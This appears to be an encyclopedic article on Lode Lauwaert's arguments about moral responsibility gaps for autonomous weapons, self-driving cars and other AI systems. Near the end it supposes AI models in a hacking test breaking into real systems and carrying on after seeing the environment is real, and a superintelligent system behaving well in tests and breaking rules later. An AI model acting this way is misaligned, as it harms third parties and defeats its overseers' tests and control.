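# Lode Lauwaert on moral responsibility and responsibility gaps for AI systems

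## What is a responsibility gap, and which argument does Lauwaert answer?

A responsibility gap occurs when a machine causes harm that seems to call for blame, but nobody is morally responsible for it. In the usual example, a commander sends out a military drone that finds and attacks targets by itself, and the drone kills a civilian. If a soldier had fired the shot, the soldier would be the obvious person to blame, but blaming a drone seems pointless. Neither its programmers nor the commander told it to kill this person, and the commander could not call it back. Several philosophers have concluded that it would be unfair to blame anyone.

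The same question comes up for any *autonomous system*, a system that, once started, selects its actions without further human intervention, often by rules it has learned from data. Examples include self-driving cars and software that looks for lung cancer in X-ray images. Autonomous weapons are called lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), and their opponents call them killer robots.

Lode Lauwaert, a philosopher of technology who holds the Ethics and AI Chair at KU Leuven in Belgium, thinks the argument for a responsibility gap fails because people can be morally responsible for what an autonomous system does even if they have no control over it at the time. Lauwaert adds that even if there were a gap, it would not necessarily be a moral problem.

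Lauwaert's position began as a reply to a single paper, in which Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, argued that armies should not use killer robots because nobody could be held responsible for their crimes. In a Dutch article, *Artificiële intelligentie en normatieve ethiek* (2019), Lauwaert agreed that there are good reasons for a ban but denied that Sparrow had found one. In 2021 he published *Wij, robots*, a Dutch book on the philosophy of technology, and a heavily reworked English translation of the 2019 article in the journal *AI & Society*. The broadest version is *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a 2025 chapter for a Cambridge handbook that he wrote with Ann-Katrien Oimann. According to its last note, the chapter is partly based on the three earlier texts, but it goes beyond weapons, with examples ranging from self-driving cars to Sony's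 robot dog AIBO. Lauwaert was also one of the supervisors of Oimann's doctoral thesis on the responsibility gap in lethal autonomous weapons systems, *Moral Responsibility and Control in Autonomous Warfare* (2025).

In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Cindy Friedman distinguishes people who doubt that gaps exist, people who accept them without much concern, and people who accept them and worry. Lauwaert and Oimann belong mainly to the first group, with the second group's view as a fallback if their doubts turn out to be wrong.

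### What "responsible" means here

Lauwaert and Oimann use a story about a laboratory to distinguish three senses of "responsibility". A scientist is handling a glass tube of poison when a fly gets into her eye. She stumbles, the tube breaks and several colleagues die. She bears *causal responsibility* for the deaths because she played a part in causing them, but that alone is no reason to punish her.

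Now suppose that she belongs to a terrorist group and drops the tube on purpose to kill her colleagues. She is then also *morally responsible*, which means that blaming or punishing her in particular would be justified. A person can be morally responsible without being punished, since some wrongs are too small to deserve it. People can also be morally responsible for good outcomes, so a person who saves lives is the right person to praise.

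Finally, *role responsibility* means the duties that come with a position. Making sure the room is sealed and the tubes have no cracks may be part of the scientist's job, and one can say so before anything goes wrong.

These senses of responsibility are connected. A person is morally responsible for a result only if they had some part in it, even one as indirect as giving an order. Someone who neglects a duty can also be blamed for the consequences. If it was the scientist's job to keep the windows shut and she forgot, the fly is no longer an excuse.

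A responsibility gap concerns moral responsibility only. People build autonomous systems and switch them on, so there is no shortage of people with a causal part in what the systems do. Nor do the duties disappear. Lauwaert and Oimann think they become heavier, because engineers who cannot predict exactly what a system will decide have to think harder in advance about what it might do. What goes missing, if the defenders of the gap are right, is a suitable target for blame once the harm has happened. (Legal liability is a separate matter, which Lauwaert and Oimann leave aside.)

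A responsibility gap can only arise when everyone involved did their job, because neglecting a duty already makes someone blameworthy. An engineer who skipped the tests, or a commander who never read the warnings, is to blame however advanced the machine was.

A responsibility gap also differs from a case where someone is responsible but nobody can find them. Lauwaert and Oimann give the example of stepping in chewing gum. Whoever dropped the gum did wrong and deserves a reprimand, but is long gone, and the annoyance comes from not knowing who it was.

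A further difficulty, which philosophers call the *problem of many hands*, arises when many people contribute to a harm. On 6 March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized just outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge, and nearly 200 people died. Water had come in through doors that the assistant boatman had left open before going to sleep, and someone else had failed to check them. The ship was unstable to begin with, the bulkheads on the car deck were not watertight, and the designers had put no lights in the captain's cabin. Many people were to blame, but it is very hard to settle how much of the blame belongs to each.

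This confusion arises easily with AI systems because so many people help make and use them. When it is hard to say who is responsible, people can easily conclude that nobody is. A better investigation would help in the gum and ferry cases, at least in principle, but not in a true gap, where there would be nobody responsible to find.

### Matthias and the machine that learns

Andreas Matthias, a computer programmer who moved into the ethics of robots, named the responsibility gap in a 2004 paper. The philosopher John Danaher has called the paper "an obscure article in an obscure journal", but it now generates lively debate (The Irish Times, 2023).

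In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias starts from the premise that it is unjust to blame people for things they could not control. To have control, they must know the relevant facts and be free to choose between alternatives. The usual way of assigning responsibility for machines respects this. Someone who uses a candle properly and still burns the house down is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. This division is fair because the operating manual, which for a candle is just common knowledge, lets users know what the product will do and so gives them control over it.

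A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory upsets this arrangement. Matthias describes a lift system in an office tower that analyses the building's traffic and adjusts itself to keep waiting times short. One day it leaves an important executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a good deal of money. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since installation, so nobody at the company could have predicted or prevented this. Because the lift learns by trial and error, it has to be free to make some errors while it is running, so the error isn't a defect in the usual sense.

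Matthias sees the lift as one step in a long loss of control. Programmers once wrote every line of a program and could find the line that was wrong. A neural network is a program that adjusts the strengths of many internal connections until it gives the right answers. It has no such lines, and its makers can find out what it has learned only by testing it. If it keeps learning while in use, the test results go out of date. Matthias says the programmer becomes a "creator of software organisms". Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to take responsibility for them, and these cases make up the gap. Matthias does not think society can realistically give up these machines, because simpler ones cannot handle tasks like traffic control or automated diagnosis.

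Matthias acknowledges that losses for which nobody is to blame are not new. Suppose a NASA technician is steering a vehicle on Mars by radio, with a 20-minute delay and during a sandstorm, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody blames the technician, and society bears the cost. Matthias worries that such cases will become so common that they threaten both ordinary moral practice and the law of liability.

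Matthias's argument is weakest in a footnote. The lift's manufacturer could not foresee this particular delay, but may well have known how often such lifts go wrong. Matthias answers that a statistic does not guarantee against errors and so does not help with the question of responsibility. He seems to dismiss this knowledge too quickly, because we often hold people responsible for dangers they knew only as probabilities, and Lauwaert's reply on control depends on this.

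### Sparrow's case against killer robots

Three years after Matthias, Sparrow (2007) turned a similar worry into an argument against a whole class of weapons. In *Killer Robots*, he imagines an aircraft commanded by a sophisticated artificial intelligence. It bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms and clearly want to surrender. The machine did this for a reason, not because of a targeting error or confusion about orders. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or wanted revenge for other robots. A human pilot who did this would be charged with a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try when the machine does it.

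Sparrow's argument has two premises:

1. Using a weapon in war is permissible only if someone can justly bear responsibility for the wrongful deaths it causes.
2. Nobody can justly bear responsibility for the wrongful deaths that LAWS cause.
3. Therefore it is wrong to use LAWS in war.

Sparrow places the first premise in *jus in bello*, the part of just war theory about how armies may fight. He bases it partly on respect, because killing people without anyone answering for the decision treats them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He also gives the practical reason that nobody can prosecute war crimes without identifying the criminals. Sparrow accepts that even a just war will involve some deaths, such as accidents, for which no one can fairly be blamed. He objects only to weapons that typically cause such deaths, which is partly why he thinks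 anti-personnel mines are wrong.

To support the second premise, Sparrow considers each candidate in turn. The **programmer** is at fault if the design was negligent, but it may not have been. The makers may have warned the army that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, and then responsibility passes to whoever sends it into battle anyway. More importantly, an autonomous system can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming the programmers for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

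The **commander** looks like a better candidate, and Sparrow accepts that armies would prefer this answer. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place and is responsible if it does. But a shell does not choose its target, and once a machine really does, the officer's orders influence its actions without fully determining them. The more autonomous the machine becomes, the less fair it is to hold the officer responsible for the result.

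The remaining candidate is the **machine**. To be responsible is to be a fit target for punishment, and Sparrow assumes that punishment has to make the offender suffer. Docking a robot's wages, locking it up or destroying it would count as punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that could move people to sympathy, and to remorse if it turned out to be innocent. Sparrow doubts that machines will ever be able to suffer in this way. If they could, they would be persons, and there would be no point in sending them to die in place of human soldiers.

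Sparrow compares the robots with child soldiers, who make enough of their own decisions to escape their officers' control but understand too little to deserve punishment. An army could still hold the officer responsible for everything the robots do, but Sparrow thinks this would be unjust. He therefore concludes that using LAWS is unfair either to the people they may kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

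How widely this applies depends on what "autonomous" means. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, takes a distinction from Neha Jain, who writes on the legal side of the problem. A *strongly* autonomous robot acts for its own reasons, in the light of its own experience. An *emergently* autonomous robot is only hard to predict, because it relies on sensor data and probabilistic reasoning. Sparrow's vengeful aircraft is strongly autonomous. Most of what Lauwaert and Oimann discuss is closer to the emergent kind, like the Kargu-2, a drone that, according to a United Nations report they cite, may have hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya without a data link to its operator. Sparrow concedes that weapons that are autonomous only in the sense of being unpredictable may be similar enough to artillery that the commander is responsible for what they do.

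Sparrow and Lauwaert may disagree less about the simpler weapons than their conclusions suggest. They do disagree about a weapon that really chooses its own targets. Sparrow thinks the officer who launches it is not to blame for the choice because the officer did not control it. Lauwaert disputes both of Sparrow's premises, and the objection to the second concerns this step from lack of control to lack of blame. Lauwaert summarises the objection in *Ethics of risk in the context of AI* as the claim that direct control is desirable but not necessary for responsibility.

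## Can people be responsible for a system they do not control?

### Blaming the machine

Sparrow argues that a drone cannot be to blame even if it chose its own target, because machines cannot suffer. Lauwaert and Oimann agree about today's systems. They see no point in directing punishment or indignation at something that cannot feel the effects, physically or mentally. Since current robots and software feel nothing, Lauwaert and Oimann think it would be "downright absurd" to hold them responsible.

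They are less certain about the future, because moral practices change. At the end of the eighteenth century, opponents of women's rights argued that giving women rights would require giving animals rights too, which they considered unthinkable.

The usual reason for excluding machines permanently is that they can only imitate feeling. A humanlike robot that falls down the stairs may yell and cry, but this doesn't show that it is in pain, just as a good translation doesn't show that Google Translate understands the sentence. Lauwaert and Oimann agree, but point out that robots also have hardware. Suppose scientists can replace a neuron with a microchip that sends the same signals to other cells and produces the same sensation, and over a month they replace your neurons one by one. If you could still feel pain at the end, then being made of silicon would not rule out feeling pain.

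The thought experiment assumes that the chips provide sensation, which is what a sceptic doubts. But Lauwaert and Oimann think only that it is short-sighted to dismiss the idea of robot pain as nonsense, and they do not predict that robots will feel pain.

Feeling pain would not be enough to make a robot responsible. Dogs feel pain, but nobody holds a dog morally responsible for knocking over a vase. The robot would also have to meet the other conditions that apply to people, and even then people might keep blaming only humans out of habit. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, thinks that no current system is a moral agent, but that one which learned to act out of real concern for others might bear a small share of responsibility.

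*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) proposes making some AI agents legal persons, for instance when an agent keeps running after its owner has died. Legal status could help governments manage the risks, but it would not make the agent deserve blame.

### The driver with epilepsy

Lauwaert and Oimann begin with three conditions that, on the traditional view, are together enough for moral responsibility. The first is causal involvement. The second is autonomy, which here means that a person can deliberate and decide, and that the outcome results from the decision. Someone who has decided to kill the king is not responsible for his death if another assassin, acting independently, shoots him first. The third is knowledge. People are responsible only for consequences they foresaw or should have foreseen. A driver who runs a red light and causes an accident is responsible even if she had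 never heard of the rule, because drivers have a duty to know it.

Lauwaert and Oimann write that Matthias and Sparrow add a *control condition*, under which people are responsible only for events they can still influence after those events have begun. This sounds plausible because control and responsibility usually go together. A chief executive is responsible for poor results because she could have made better decisions, while nobody is responsible for the weather.

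Their counterexample is a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure a few minutes into a journey, loses control of the car and seriously injures a cyclist. She knew beforehand that she might have a seizure and cause an accident, could weigh that risk against her wish to drive, and chose to get into the car. She meets all three traditional conditions, so Lauwaert and Oimann conclude that she is responsible despite having lost control.

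They mistakenly write that "few, if any" people will hold the driver responsible. The next sentences explain why she is responsible, so they presumably meant that few people would deny it. They make a similar slip a page later, when they write that people who take a risk accept that they may be punished if an "unforeseen" consequence occurs. The argument concerns consequences that people did foresee, or should have.

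The example refutes the control condition as Lauwaert and Oimann state it, but the driver did have control a few minutes earlier, when she decided to drive. Philosophers call this reasoning *tracing*, because it traces responsibility for a harm back to an earlier choice. It is also why we don't excuse drunk drivers for being too drunk to steer.

Matthias could probably accept all this, because his idea of control includes knowing what a machine will do. He could blame the driver and still excuse the manufacturer of a lift that learned to do something unexpected. He and Lauwaert would then disagree about whether knowing the general kind of thing that might go wrong is enough to make someone responsible.

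### From the driver to the commander

Lauwaert and Oimann think it is enough. They apply their conditions to a commander whose autonomous weapon kills a civilian and to the owner of a self-driving car that hits a cyclist. Many other people, including investors and programmers, helped create these machines, but the user is the most obvious candidate for blame.

Both users play a causal part by putting the machine to work. Neither can know when or where it will go wrong, but the kinds of accident are limited. Everyone knows that a weapon may kill civilians or destroy their homes, and that a car may hit someone. A user who has never thought about this should have done so.

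Both users can also weigh the benefits against the dangers. The commander can set fewer deaths among her own soldiers against the chance of a war crime, and the car owner can set the chance to work on the way against the chance of a crash. If they go ahead, Lauwaert and Oimann argue, it is justifiable to hold them responsible when the harm occurs. Critics must either show what is wrong with the way we already blame people like the driver with epilepsy, or find a difference that matters. (They accept that there may still be a gap when nobody could have foreseen the harm.)

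A seizure doesn't make decisions, but a child does, so their example of a child soldier comes closer. An officer gives a child a weapon to fight the enemy, and the child kills innocent civilians. Few people would hold the child responsible, but most would blame the officer, who took the risk knowing that the child would be beyond control. Sparrow draws the opposite lesson from child armies, whose victims, he says, die "without anyone being responsible for their deaths". That seems too generous to the officers. But the officer may seem so clearly to blame because arming a child is a serious wrong whatever the child does next, while whether it is wrong to use an autonomous weapon is the question in dispute.

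The law has a doctrine for people who use others to commit crimes. Danaher gives the example of Grace, who mixes poison with sugar and asks her ten-year-old son to put some in his father's tea. Only Grace is guilty. But Grace intended the death, so the doctrine does not cover cases where a robot goes beyond what its commander authorised. Lawyers would then have to ask whether the commander showed something like recklessness, which means consciously disregarding a substantial risk. They disagree about whether a commander must have recognised the danger to a particular group of people or only the general danger of killing civilians. Lauwaert's argument works only if recognising the general danger is enough.

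Lauwaert and Oimann also consider a reason for doubt. A soldier who shoots a terror suspect with a working pistol is fully, or almost fully, responsible for the death. Now suppose the soldier is far from the war zone and uses a semi-automatic drone, which searches for the suspect and reports what it finds. The soldier checks the result and gives the order to fire, but a manufacturing defect has led the drone to the wrong person. The soldier still bears some responsibility, but most people would say less than with the pistol. If responsibility shrinks when a machine takes over part of the work, it might disappear when the machine takes over all of it.

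This doesn't follow, because the soldier with the drone still decides whether to fire. False information reduces the blame, so the example is about knowledge more than control. Sparrow raises the same problem for fighter pilots who rely on a computer to tell friend from foe. The drone example does suggest that responsibility comes in degrees, and Lauwaert and Oimann do not say how much of it a commander keeps. To deny that there is a gap, they need only one person who is responsible to some extent.

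### Is it enough to take a risk knowingly?

Sparrow holds that a commander who knowingly takes the risk of using a merely unpredictable weapon can be responsible for what it does. He thinks this does not apply to a weapon that really chooses its targets, because nobody else can be responsible for what an agent does autonomously.

That principle looks too strong. If I lend my car to a friend who is obviously drunk, and he crashes it, he is to blame for driving, but I also deserve some of the blame for lending it to him.

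Lauwaert's argument also answers part of Sparrow's worry that blaming the officer would be unfair. An officer who knew the danger and was free not to deploy the weapon can't complain that she had no say. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest an explicit bargain in which a person gets the prestige of an office and agrees in advance to answer for what the machine does. The officer would at least know what she was accepting. But Sparrow's worry is about whether the officer deserves the blame, and a person can agree to take blame she doesn't deserve.

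A bigger problem is that Lauwaert and Oimann's three conditions seem to apply to too many people. In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener discusses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver caused the child's death, decided to drive, and knew that lorries sometimes kill people. The three conditions make him a candidate for punishment, but hardly anyone would want to punish him.

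The driver with epilepsy seems different because she took an *unreasonable* risk. If she had gone years without a seizure and her doctor had told her she could drive, we would probably judge her much as we judge the lorry driver. In *Cognitive Bioprediction and Moral Responsibility*, Prince, Walvisch and colleagues (2026) defend a view of this kind, tracing responsibility for harm during a medical episode to an earlier failure to take reasonable precautions. What is reasonable depends on how likely and serious the harm is, how reliable the warning was, and how burdensome the precaution would be.

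Prince and colleagues discuss a 2023 crash in Daylesford, Australia, in which a man with diabetes drove into a hotel's outdoor dining area and killed five people. About 50 minutes earlier, he had measured his blood sugar at 2.9 millimoles per litre (below 4.0 is too low), and his phone had then given repeated alerts. A deli where he tried to buy food turned him away because it was full, and he later drove on. A magistrate dismissed all 14 charges because the prosecution could not prove that he was acting voluntarily. Prince and colleagues think the case might have gone differently if his device had predicted the danger while he could still understand the warning and act on it. Criminal courts require more proof than everyday moral judgement does, but the case shows that a known illness and a terrible outcome are not enough to settle who is to blame.

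The owner of a self-driving car is an even harder case for Lauwaert. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that everyone who uses such a car takes about the same risk. A user whose car hits someone did nothing different from the others and was just unlucky. If the cars are safer than human drivers, this user even did better than people who drive themselves. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin therefore think that all users should share the costs of accidents, through a tax or compulsory insurance, and that nobody should blame the user whose car hit someone.

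Lauwaert and Oimann could reply that we often blame unlucky drivers. But our habits of blaming are not always a good guide to who is responsible. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* that people tend to hold the driver of a partly automated car primarily responsible for a crash, even though drivers have trouble taking over at short notice.

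Porter supplies the condition that seems to be missing, arguing that people who hand a task to an autonomous system are open to moral judgement for what it does, but are to blame only if they were negligent or their purpose did not justify the risk. A commander who sends a poorly tested weapon into a crowded town would be to blame, but one who uses a well-tested weapon carefully and for a good enough reason would not.

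This is more plausible than blaming everyone who knowingly takes a risk, but it also weakens the argument against the gap. Nobody doubts that reckless commanders are to blame. The dispute is about cases in which everyone did their job, and these look more like the lorry driver's accident than the epileptic driver's.

### Controlling a risk

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, also thinks the commander can be responsible, but he keeps the control condition and asks what the commander controls. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and it would not happen in any of them without that order.

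Suppose a commander orders a reliable autonomous weapon to bomb a particular compound. The weapon bombs the compound if she gives the order and not otherwise, so she controls whether this happens. Now suppose she orders it to patrol a large region and attack legitimate targets, and it bombs one. The same order might have led it to bomb a different target, or none, so she doesn't control whether it bombs that target. But she does control whether there is any risk of a bombing.

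Himmelreich sets out three claims that cannot all be true:

1. The commander does not control whether the weapon bombs this particular target.
2. Responsibility requires control.
3. The commander is responsible for the bombing of this particular target.

Lauwaert rejects the second claim. Himmelreich rejects the third and says the commander is responsible for taking the risk. He compares her with a killer who has two victims at his mercy and starts a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer does not control which victim dies, but he is plainly responsible, and Himmelreich thinks this is partly because the killer controls whether one of them dies.

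The two views differ when luck is involved. Suppose two commanders send out identical weapons in identical conditions, and only one of the weapons kills surrendering soldiers. For Himmelreich, both commanders are responsible for the same thing, the risk they took. For Lauwaert and Oimann, a risk-taker becomes a candidate for punishment when the harm occurs, so only the commander whose weapon killed the soldiers is one. Himmelreich's view seems fairer to the unlucky commander. But it leaves nobody responsible for the deaths themselves, and Sparrow insists that somebody must be.

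Himmelreich also separates having to answer for a decision from being to blame for it. If the head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber, and the climber and a ranger die, she has to explain why she took the risk. She is to blame only if she decided badly, for example through recklessness or negligence. Kiener thinks even the faultless lorry driver owes the child's parents an explanation, though he may have little more to say than that he did his best.

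A careful commander could owe the same to the families of people her weapon killed. That would partly meet Sparrow's demand that the families get an answer, since she could tell them why she sent the weapon, though perhaps not why it attacked their relatives. She would still not be morally responsible in Lauwaert and Oimann's sense, because she would not be a fit target for punishment.

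## Does the argument hold for unforeseen harm and military command?

Lauwaert and Oimann defend blaming the commander under the heading "There Is No Responsibility Gap", but they end that part of the chapter with a much weaker claim, that a lack of control does not necessarily lead to a gap. There may still be one if nobody could have foreseen the harm, or if nobody meets one of the other conditions. In the abstract of *Artificial intelligence and responsibility* (2021), Lauwaert likewise does not claim to refute the gap in every case.

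A single case in which a commander is responsible disproves the claim that nobody is ever responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. But it is little evidence about other cases, in which the weapon may do something nobody could have expected. Matthias claimed only that nobody is responsible for a growing class of machine actions, and Sparrow objects to weapons that typically kill without anyone being to blame. Lauwaert's argument answers them only if most of the harm that autonomous systems do is foreseeable.

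It also matters what the person is responsible for. Oimann (2023), in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, sorts the debate by three questions: whether gaps exist, whether they are a new moral problem, and whether anyone can close them. On the first, Oimann thinks some critics miss the point when they say we can always blame someone, such as an engineer, who took a risk or had a duty to prevent harm. People who believe in the gap are asking whether an autonomous weapon's users are morally responsible for what it did. An engineer's responsibility for the design does not answer that question, just as a gun maker's duty to make safe guns does not determine whether the person who fired one is to blame.

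Lauwaert's argument holds here when it assigns responsibility to the commander, who is a user. But makers and users are becoming harder to tell apart, because developers now make some of the targeting decisions that soldiers used to make.

### How much must a person foresee?

Lauwaert and Oimann want a knowledge condition that requires the commander to foresee the kind of accident but not its time and place. A stricter condition would excuse everyone, since nobody can foresee that a particular drone will hit a particular house at noon. If foreseeing that something will eventually go wrong were enough, no one would be excused, because anybody can foresee that.

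They do not say how broad a kind can be. Long waits are a familiar kind of lift failure, so on a broad reading Matthias's manufacturer should have foreseen the executive's missed meeting. On a narrow reading, it could not have foreseen a delay caused by behaviour the lift had learned on its own.

One sensible test is whether the knowledge would have helped the person take precautions. A commander who knows only that autonomous weapons sometimes kill civilians can't do much about it except not use them. If she knows from test reports that a weapon mistakes long-handled tools for rifles, she can keep it away from farmland.

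Lauwaert and Oimann describe two conditions for how likely the harm must be. In their main text, they think it is enough for users to know that such accidents can happen. But in a note, they say the ordinary view requires a person to foresee that the device will cause, or is likely to cause, a certain kind of outcome. A well-tested weapon may be unlikely to kill a civilian on any given mission, in which case its commander would meet the condition in the text but not the one in the note.

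Tracing can also deal with ignorance. We can blame the commander for putting the test reports aside unread, but only if she could have foreseen at the time what that might lead to. If no reasonable test would have revealed the fault, there may be no earlier choice to blame anyone for.

Oimann expects it to be very difficult to say how much a commander should know. Officers usually train their own soldiers, but other people will have shaped most of what an autonomous weapon has learned. The difficulty also depends on where the weapon is used. South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry gun is meant to eliminate whatever enters a fixed zone on the border with North Korea, so it is fairly easy to say what could go wrong. A weapon that searches a city and identifies enemies from people's behaviour could go wrong in many more ways.

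Lauwaert has acknowledged that this part of the argument needs work. In the abstract of a 2023 keynote, *Ethics of risk in the context of AI*, Lauwaert called the notion of risk in AI "underdeveloped" and asked whether AI changes how we should assess risks.

One reason to think it does is that often nobody knows the odds. Doctors have treated many people with epilepsy, so they can give a driver who has it some idea of her chance of a seizure. A commander who sends a newly trained weapon into an unfamiliar city has no comparable experience to draw on. She knows that it might kill civilians, but not whether this will happen on one mission in ten or one in ten thousand. This makes it hard for her to do what Lauwaert and Oimann expect of her, which is to weigh the benefits against the dangers.

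### Robotaxis and cybersecurity tests

Lauwaert and Oimann do not discuss robotaxis or cybersecurity tests, so how their conditions apply to them is a matter of interpretation.

The chapter first names the "occupant" of a self-driving car as the obvious culprit, and later the "owner". These are often the same person, but a passenger in one of Waymo's robotaxis neither owns the car nor puts it on the road. Blaming her for a crash would be like blaming a bus passenger for the driver's mistake, yet she seems to meet all three conditions, because she chose to take the ride and knows that cars sometimes hit people. Waymo's position is more like the commander's, because it decides where and when the cars drive.

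If a robotaxi drives into a road closed for construction and injures a worker, the company that runs it could hardly call the harm unforeseeable, since roads often close for repairs.

A company whose self-driving cars have driven millions of miles can also estimate how many people the cars will injure, even if they crash less often than human drivers do. If foreseeing the kind of accident is enough for responsibility, the company is responsible for all those injuries, however careful it has been. Most of us would first want to know whether it could reasonably have prevented them. Lauwaert and Oimann also think an organisation can be morally responsible, but this is debatable, and if they are wrong, we would need to find a responsible person inside the company.

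For the other case, suppose a company wants to test how well its AI models can break into computers. It tells the models that they are in a simulation, but a configuration error connects them to the internet, and they break into somebody's real systems.

The testers may not have expected the models to reach any real systems. But people who ask a capable model to break into computers ought to consider what would happen if the test environment leaked, so it seems somebody should have foreseen this kind of harm. If so, we still have to find out who should have checked the connection, but that is a problem of many hands rather than a responsibility gap.

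The case is harder if the models came across evidence that their surroundings were real and carried on. A person who did that would deserve blame, but Lauwaert and Oimann do not think today's systems can deserve it. The case for a responsibility gap is therefore stronger if the testers had good reason to think the models would stop. *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) makes the related point that autonomous weapons' mistakes are likely to come from a series of linked errors by people and machines.

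### Do warnings make harm foreseeable?

The more people warn about AI accidents, the harder it is to claim that nobody could have foreseen them. Lauwaert (2025) adds to these warnings in *Wat niemand ons vertelt (ook ChatGPT niet)* ("What nobody tells us, not even ChatGPT"). He argues that technology did great damage before AI, so it is reasonable to expect that AI will cause catastrophes too, intentionally or not. One of the dangers he lists is large accidents resulting from the race between companies such as OpenAI and Google.

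A developer who has read the book can't claim never to have thought of large accidents. But such a general warning does little to help them choose precautions. One of Lauwaert's examples of unintended harm is CFCs, the coolants that damaged the ozone layer. Telling an early refrigerator maker that new technology often has bad side effects would not have led anyone to check whether CFCs harmed the ozone layer.

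In an invented conversation in the book, an AI researcher also tells a sceptical friend that superintelligent systems might do things people could not foresee, because the systems are cleverer than people. Such a system might also behave perfectly in tests and break the rules afterwards. If the researcher is right, nobody will meet the knowledge condition for the particular things it does.

But it would be strange if this excused the people who released it. They would have known that they could not predict its behaviour, and we could trace the harm back to their decision to release it anyway. Whether they deserve blame would then depend on whether the risk was reasonable. Lauwaert can't treat every release as an unreasonable risk, since he expects AI to bring great benefits and does not want to stop its development altogether.

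### Command responsibility and control

Armies have long had to decide when one person should answer for what another chose to do, and Oimann has done most of her research in this area. Lauwaert supervised her doctoral thesis, *Moral Responsibility and Control in Autonomous Warfare*, with Carl Ceulemans and Stefan Rummens. The Royal Military Academy in Brussels and KU Leuven awarded her the doctorate in January 2025.

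*Command responsibility* is a doctrine of international criminal law that makes superiors liable for their subordinates' crimes if they had control over the subordinates, knew or had reason to know about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. They need not have ordered the crimes. This makes the doctrine attractive to people who want to close the responsibility gap, since an autonomous weapon could take the place of the subordinate. Scharf and Bazzy (2026) discuss adapting it in this way in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*.

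The main obstacle to applying command responsibility to lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) is the requirement of control. *Why Command Responsibility May (not) Be a Solution to Address Responsibility Gaps* (Oimann, 2023) examines whether this requirement rules the doctrine out. International courts require "effective control", meaning a real ability to prevent or punish the crimes, not just substantial influence.

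The appeals judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal applied this requirement strictly in the case of Enver Hadžihasanović, a general in the Bosnian army. He may have benefited from the fighting of a foreign volunteer unit called El Mujahedin, but the judges held that this did not show he controlled it. They also could not infer his control from the fact that nobody else was in charge. The same reasoning would prevent a court from holding a commander liable for unlawful harm caused by an autonomous weapon just because nobody else could be held liable.

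Some legal scholars conclude that commanders could never have effective control over autonomous weapons. Oimann is less categorical, because commanders would still decide where, when and against whom a weapon may use force. But the weapon's ability to learn could weaken their control over it, and they might then be blamed merely because of their place in the chain of command. Another objection is that command responsibility requires a subordinate who has done wrong, and a machine that cannot act consciously may be unable to do wrong.

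Command responsibility concerns an omission. The superior could have stopped or punished the soldiers and did not. This kind of blame requires control, because it makes no sense to blame people for failing to do what they were unable to do. The doctrine is compatible with Lauwaert's claim that people can be responsible without control, because he blames the commander for an act, sending out the weapon. For that, she needs a real choice about whether to send it, as Himmelreich also says, but she does not need to be able to call it back.

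Some tension remains, because the courts' reason for requiring control is partly moral. Judges have warned that it would be unjust to hold people responsible for the acts of others over whom they had little or no control, which is close to Sparrow's view. Lauwaert could reply that a general may inherit undisciplined troops, whereas the commander in his example chose to launch the weapon. But he can't then use command responsibility to support his argument. The doctrine applies only if commanders have effective control over their weapons, and in that case even someone who accepts the control condition can blame them.

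The case law is more helpful on what a commander must know. In the case of Ignace Bagilishema, a Rwandan mayor, the appeals judges distinguished knowing about the general situation in Rwanda from having information that his own subordinates might commit crimes. The second kind of information could put a superior on notice even without details of particular crimes. By the same standard, a commander would need some warning about the weapon she was using, and knowing that autonomous weapons sometimes kill civilians would not be enough.

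### What is the commander responsible for?

In *Command responsibility in military AI contexts*, Oimann and Salatino (2025) compare the doctrine with psychological findings about blame. Markus Kneer and Markus Christen gave people in Japan, Germany and the United States a version of Sparrow's story about a war crime. German and American participants held the commander more responsible for sending an autonomous weapon than for sending a human pilot, while Japanese participants held the commander equally responsible in both cases. But participants held the commander who sent the weapon less responsible than a human pilot who committed the crime.

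Other experiments looked at how responsible commanders themselves feel. Emilie Caspar and colleagues had volunteers take turns as a commander, an agent and a victim. The commander ordered the agent to give the victim painful electric shocks. Participants estimated the time between an action and its result, which seems shorter to people who feel that they caused the result. By this measure, both commanders and agents felt less that they had caused the result than people who acted on their own.

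Oimann and Salatino worry that commanders of machines may feel less responsible too. The evidence is mixed, since commanders in a later experiment rated themselves as more responsible when they gave orders to a robot than to a person.

In any case, Oimann and Salatino do not think such psychological findings can settle who is to blame. An American military commission sentenced the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for atrocities by his troops in the Philippines, without evidence that he had ordered or known about them. Yamashita said that communications had broken down and he could not control his men. Oimann and Salatino point out that the verdict was controversial because people doubted his control and knowledge, and that whether he felt responsible did not matter. They conclude that the psychological evidence is a reason for caution but does not rule out command responsibility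 for AI.

Oimann and Salatino also distinguish responsibility for using a dangerous machine from responsibility for the harm it then does. Commanders seem to be responsible for using it. But a human subordinate would have carried part of the responsibility for the harm, and a machine can't. They doubt that this part can pass entirely to the commander, which would leave some "residual responsibility".

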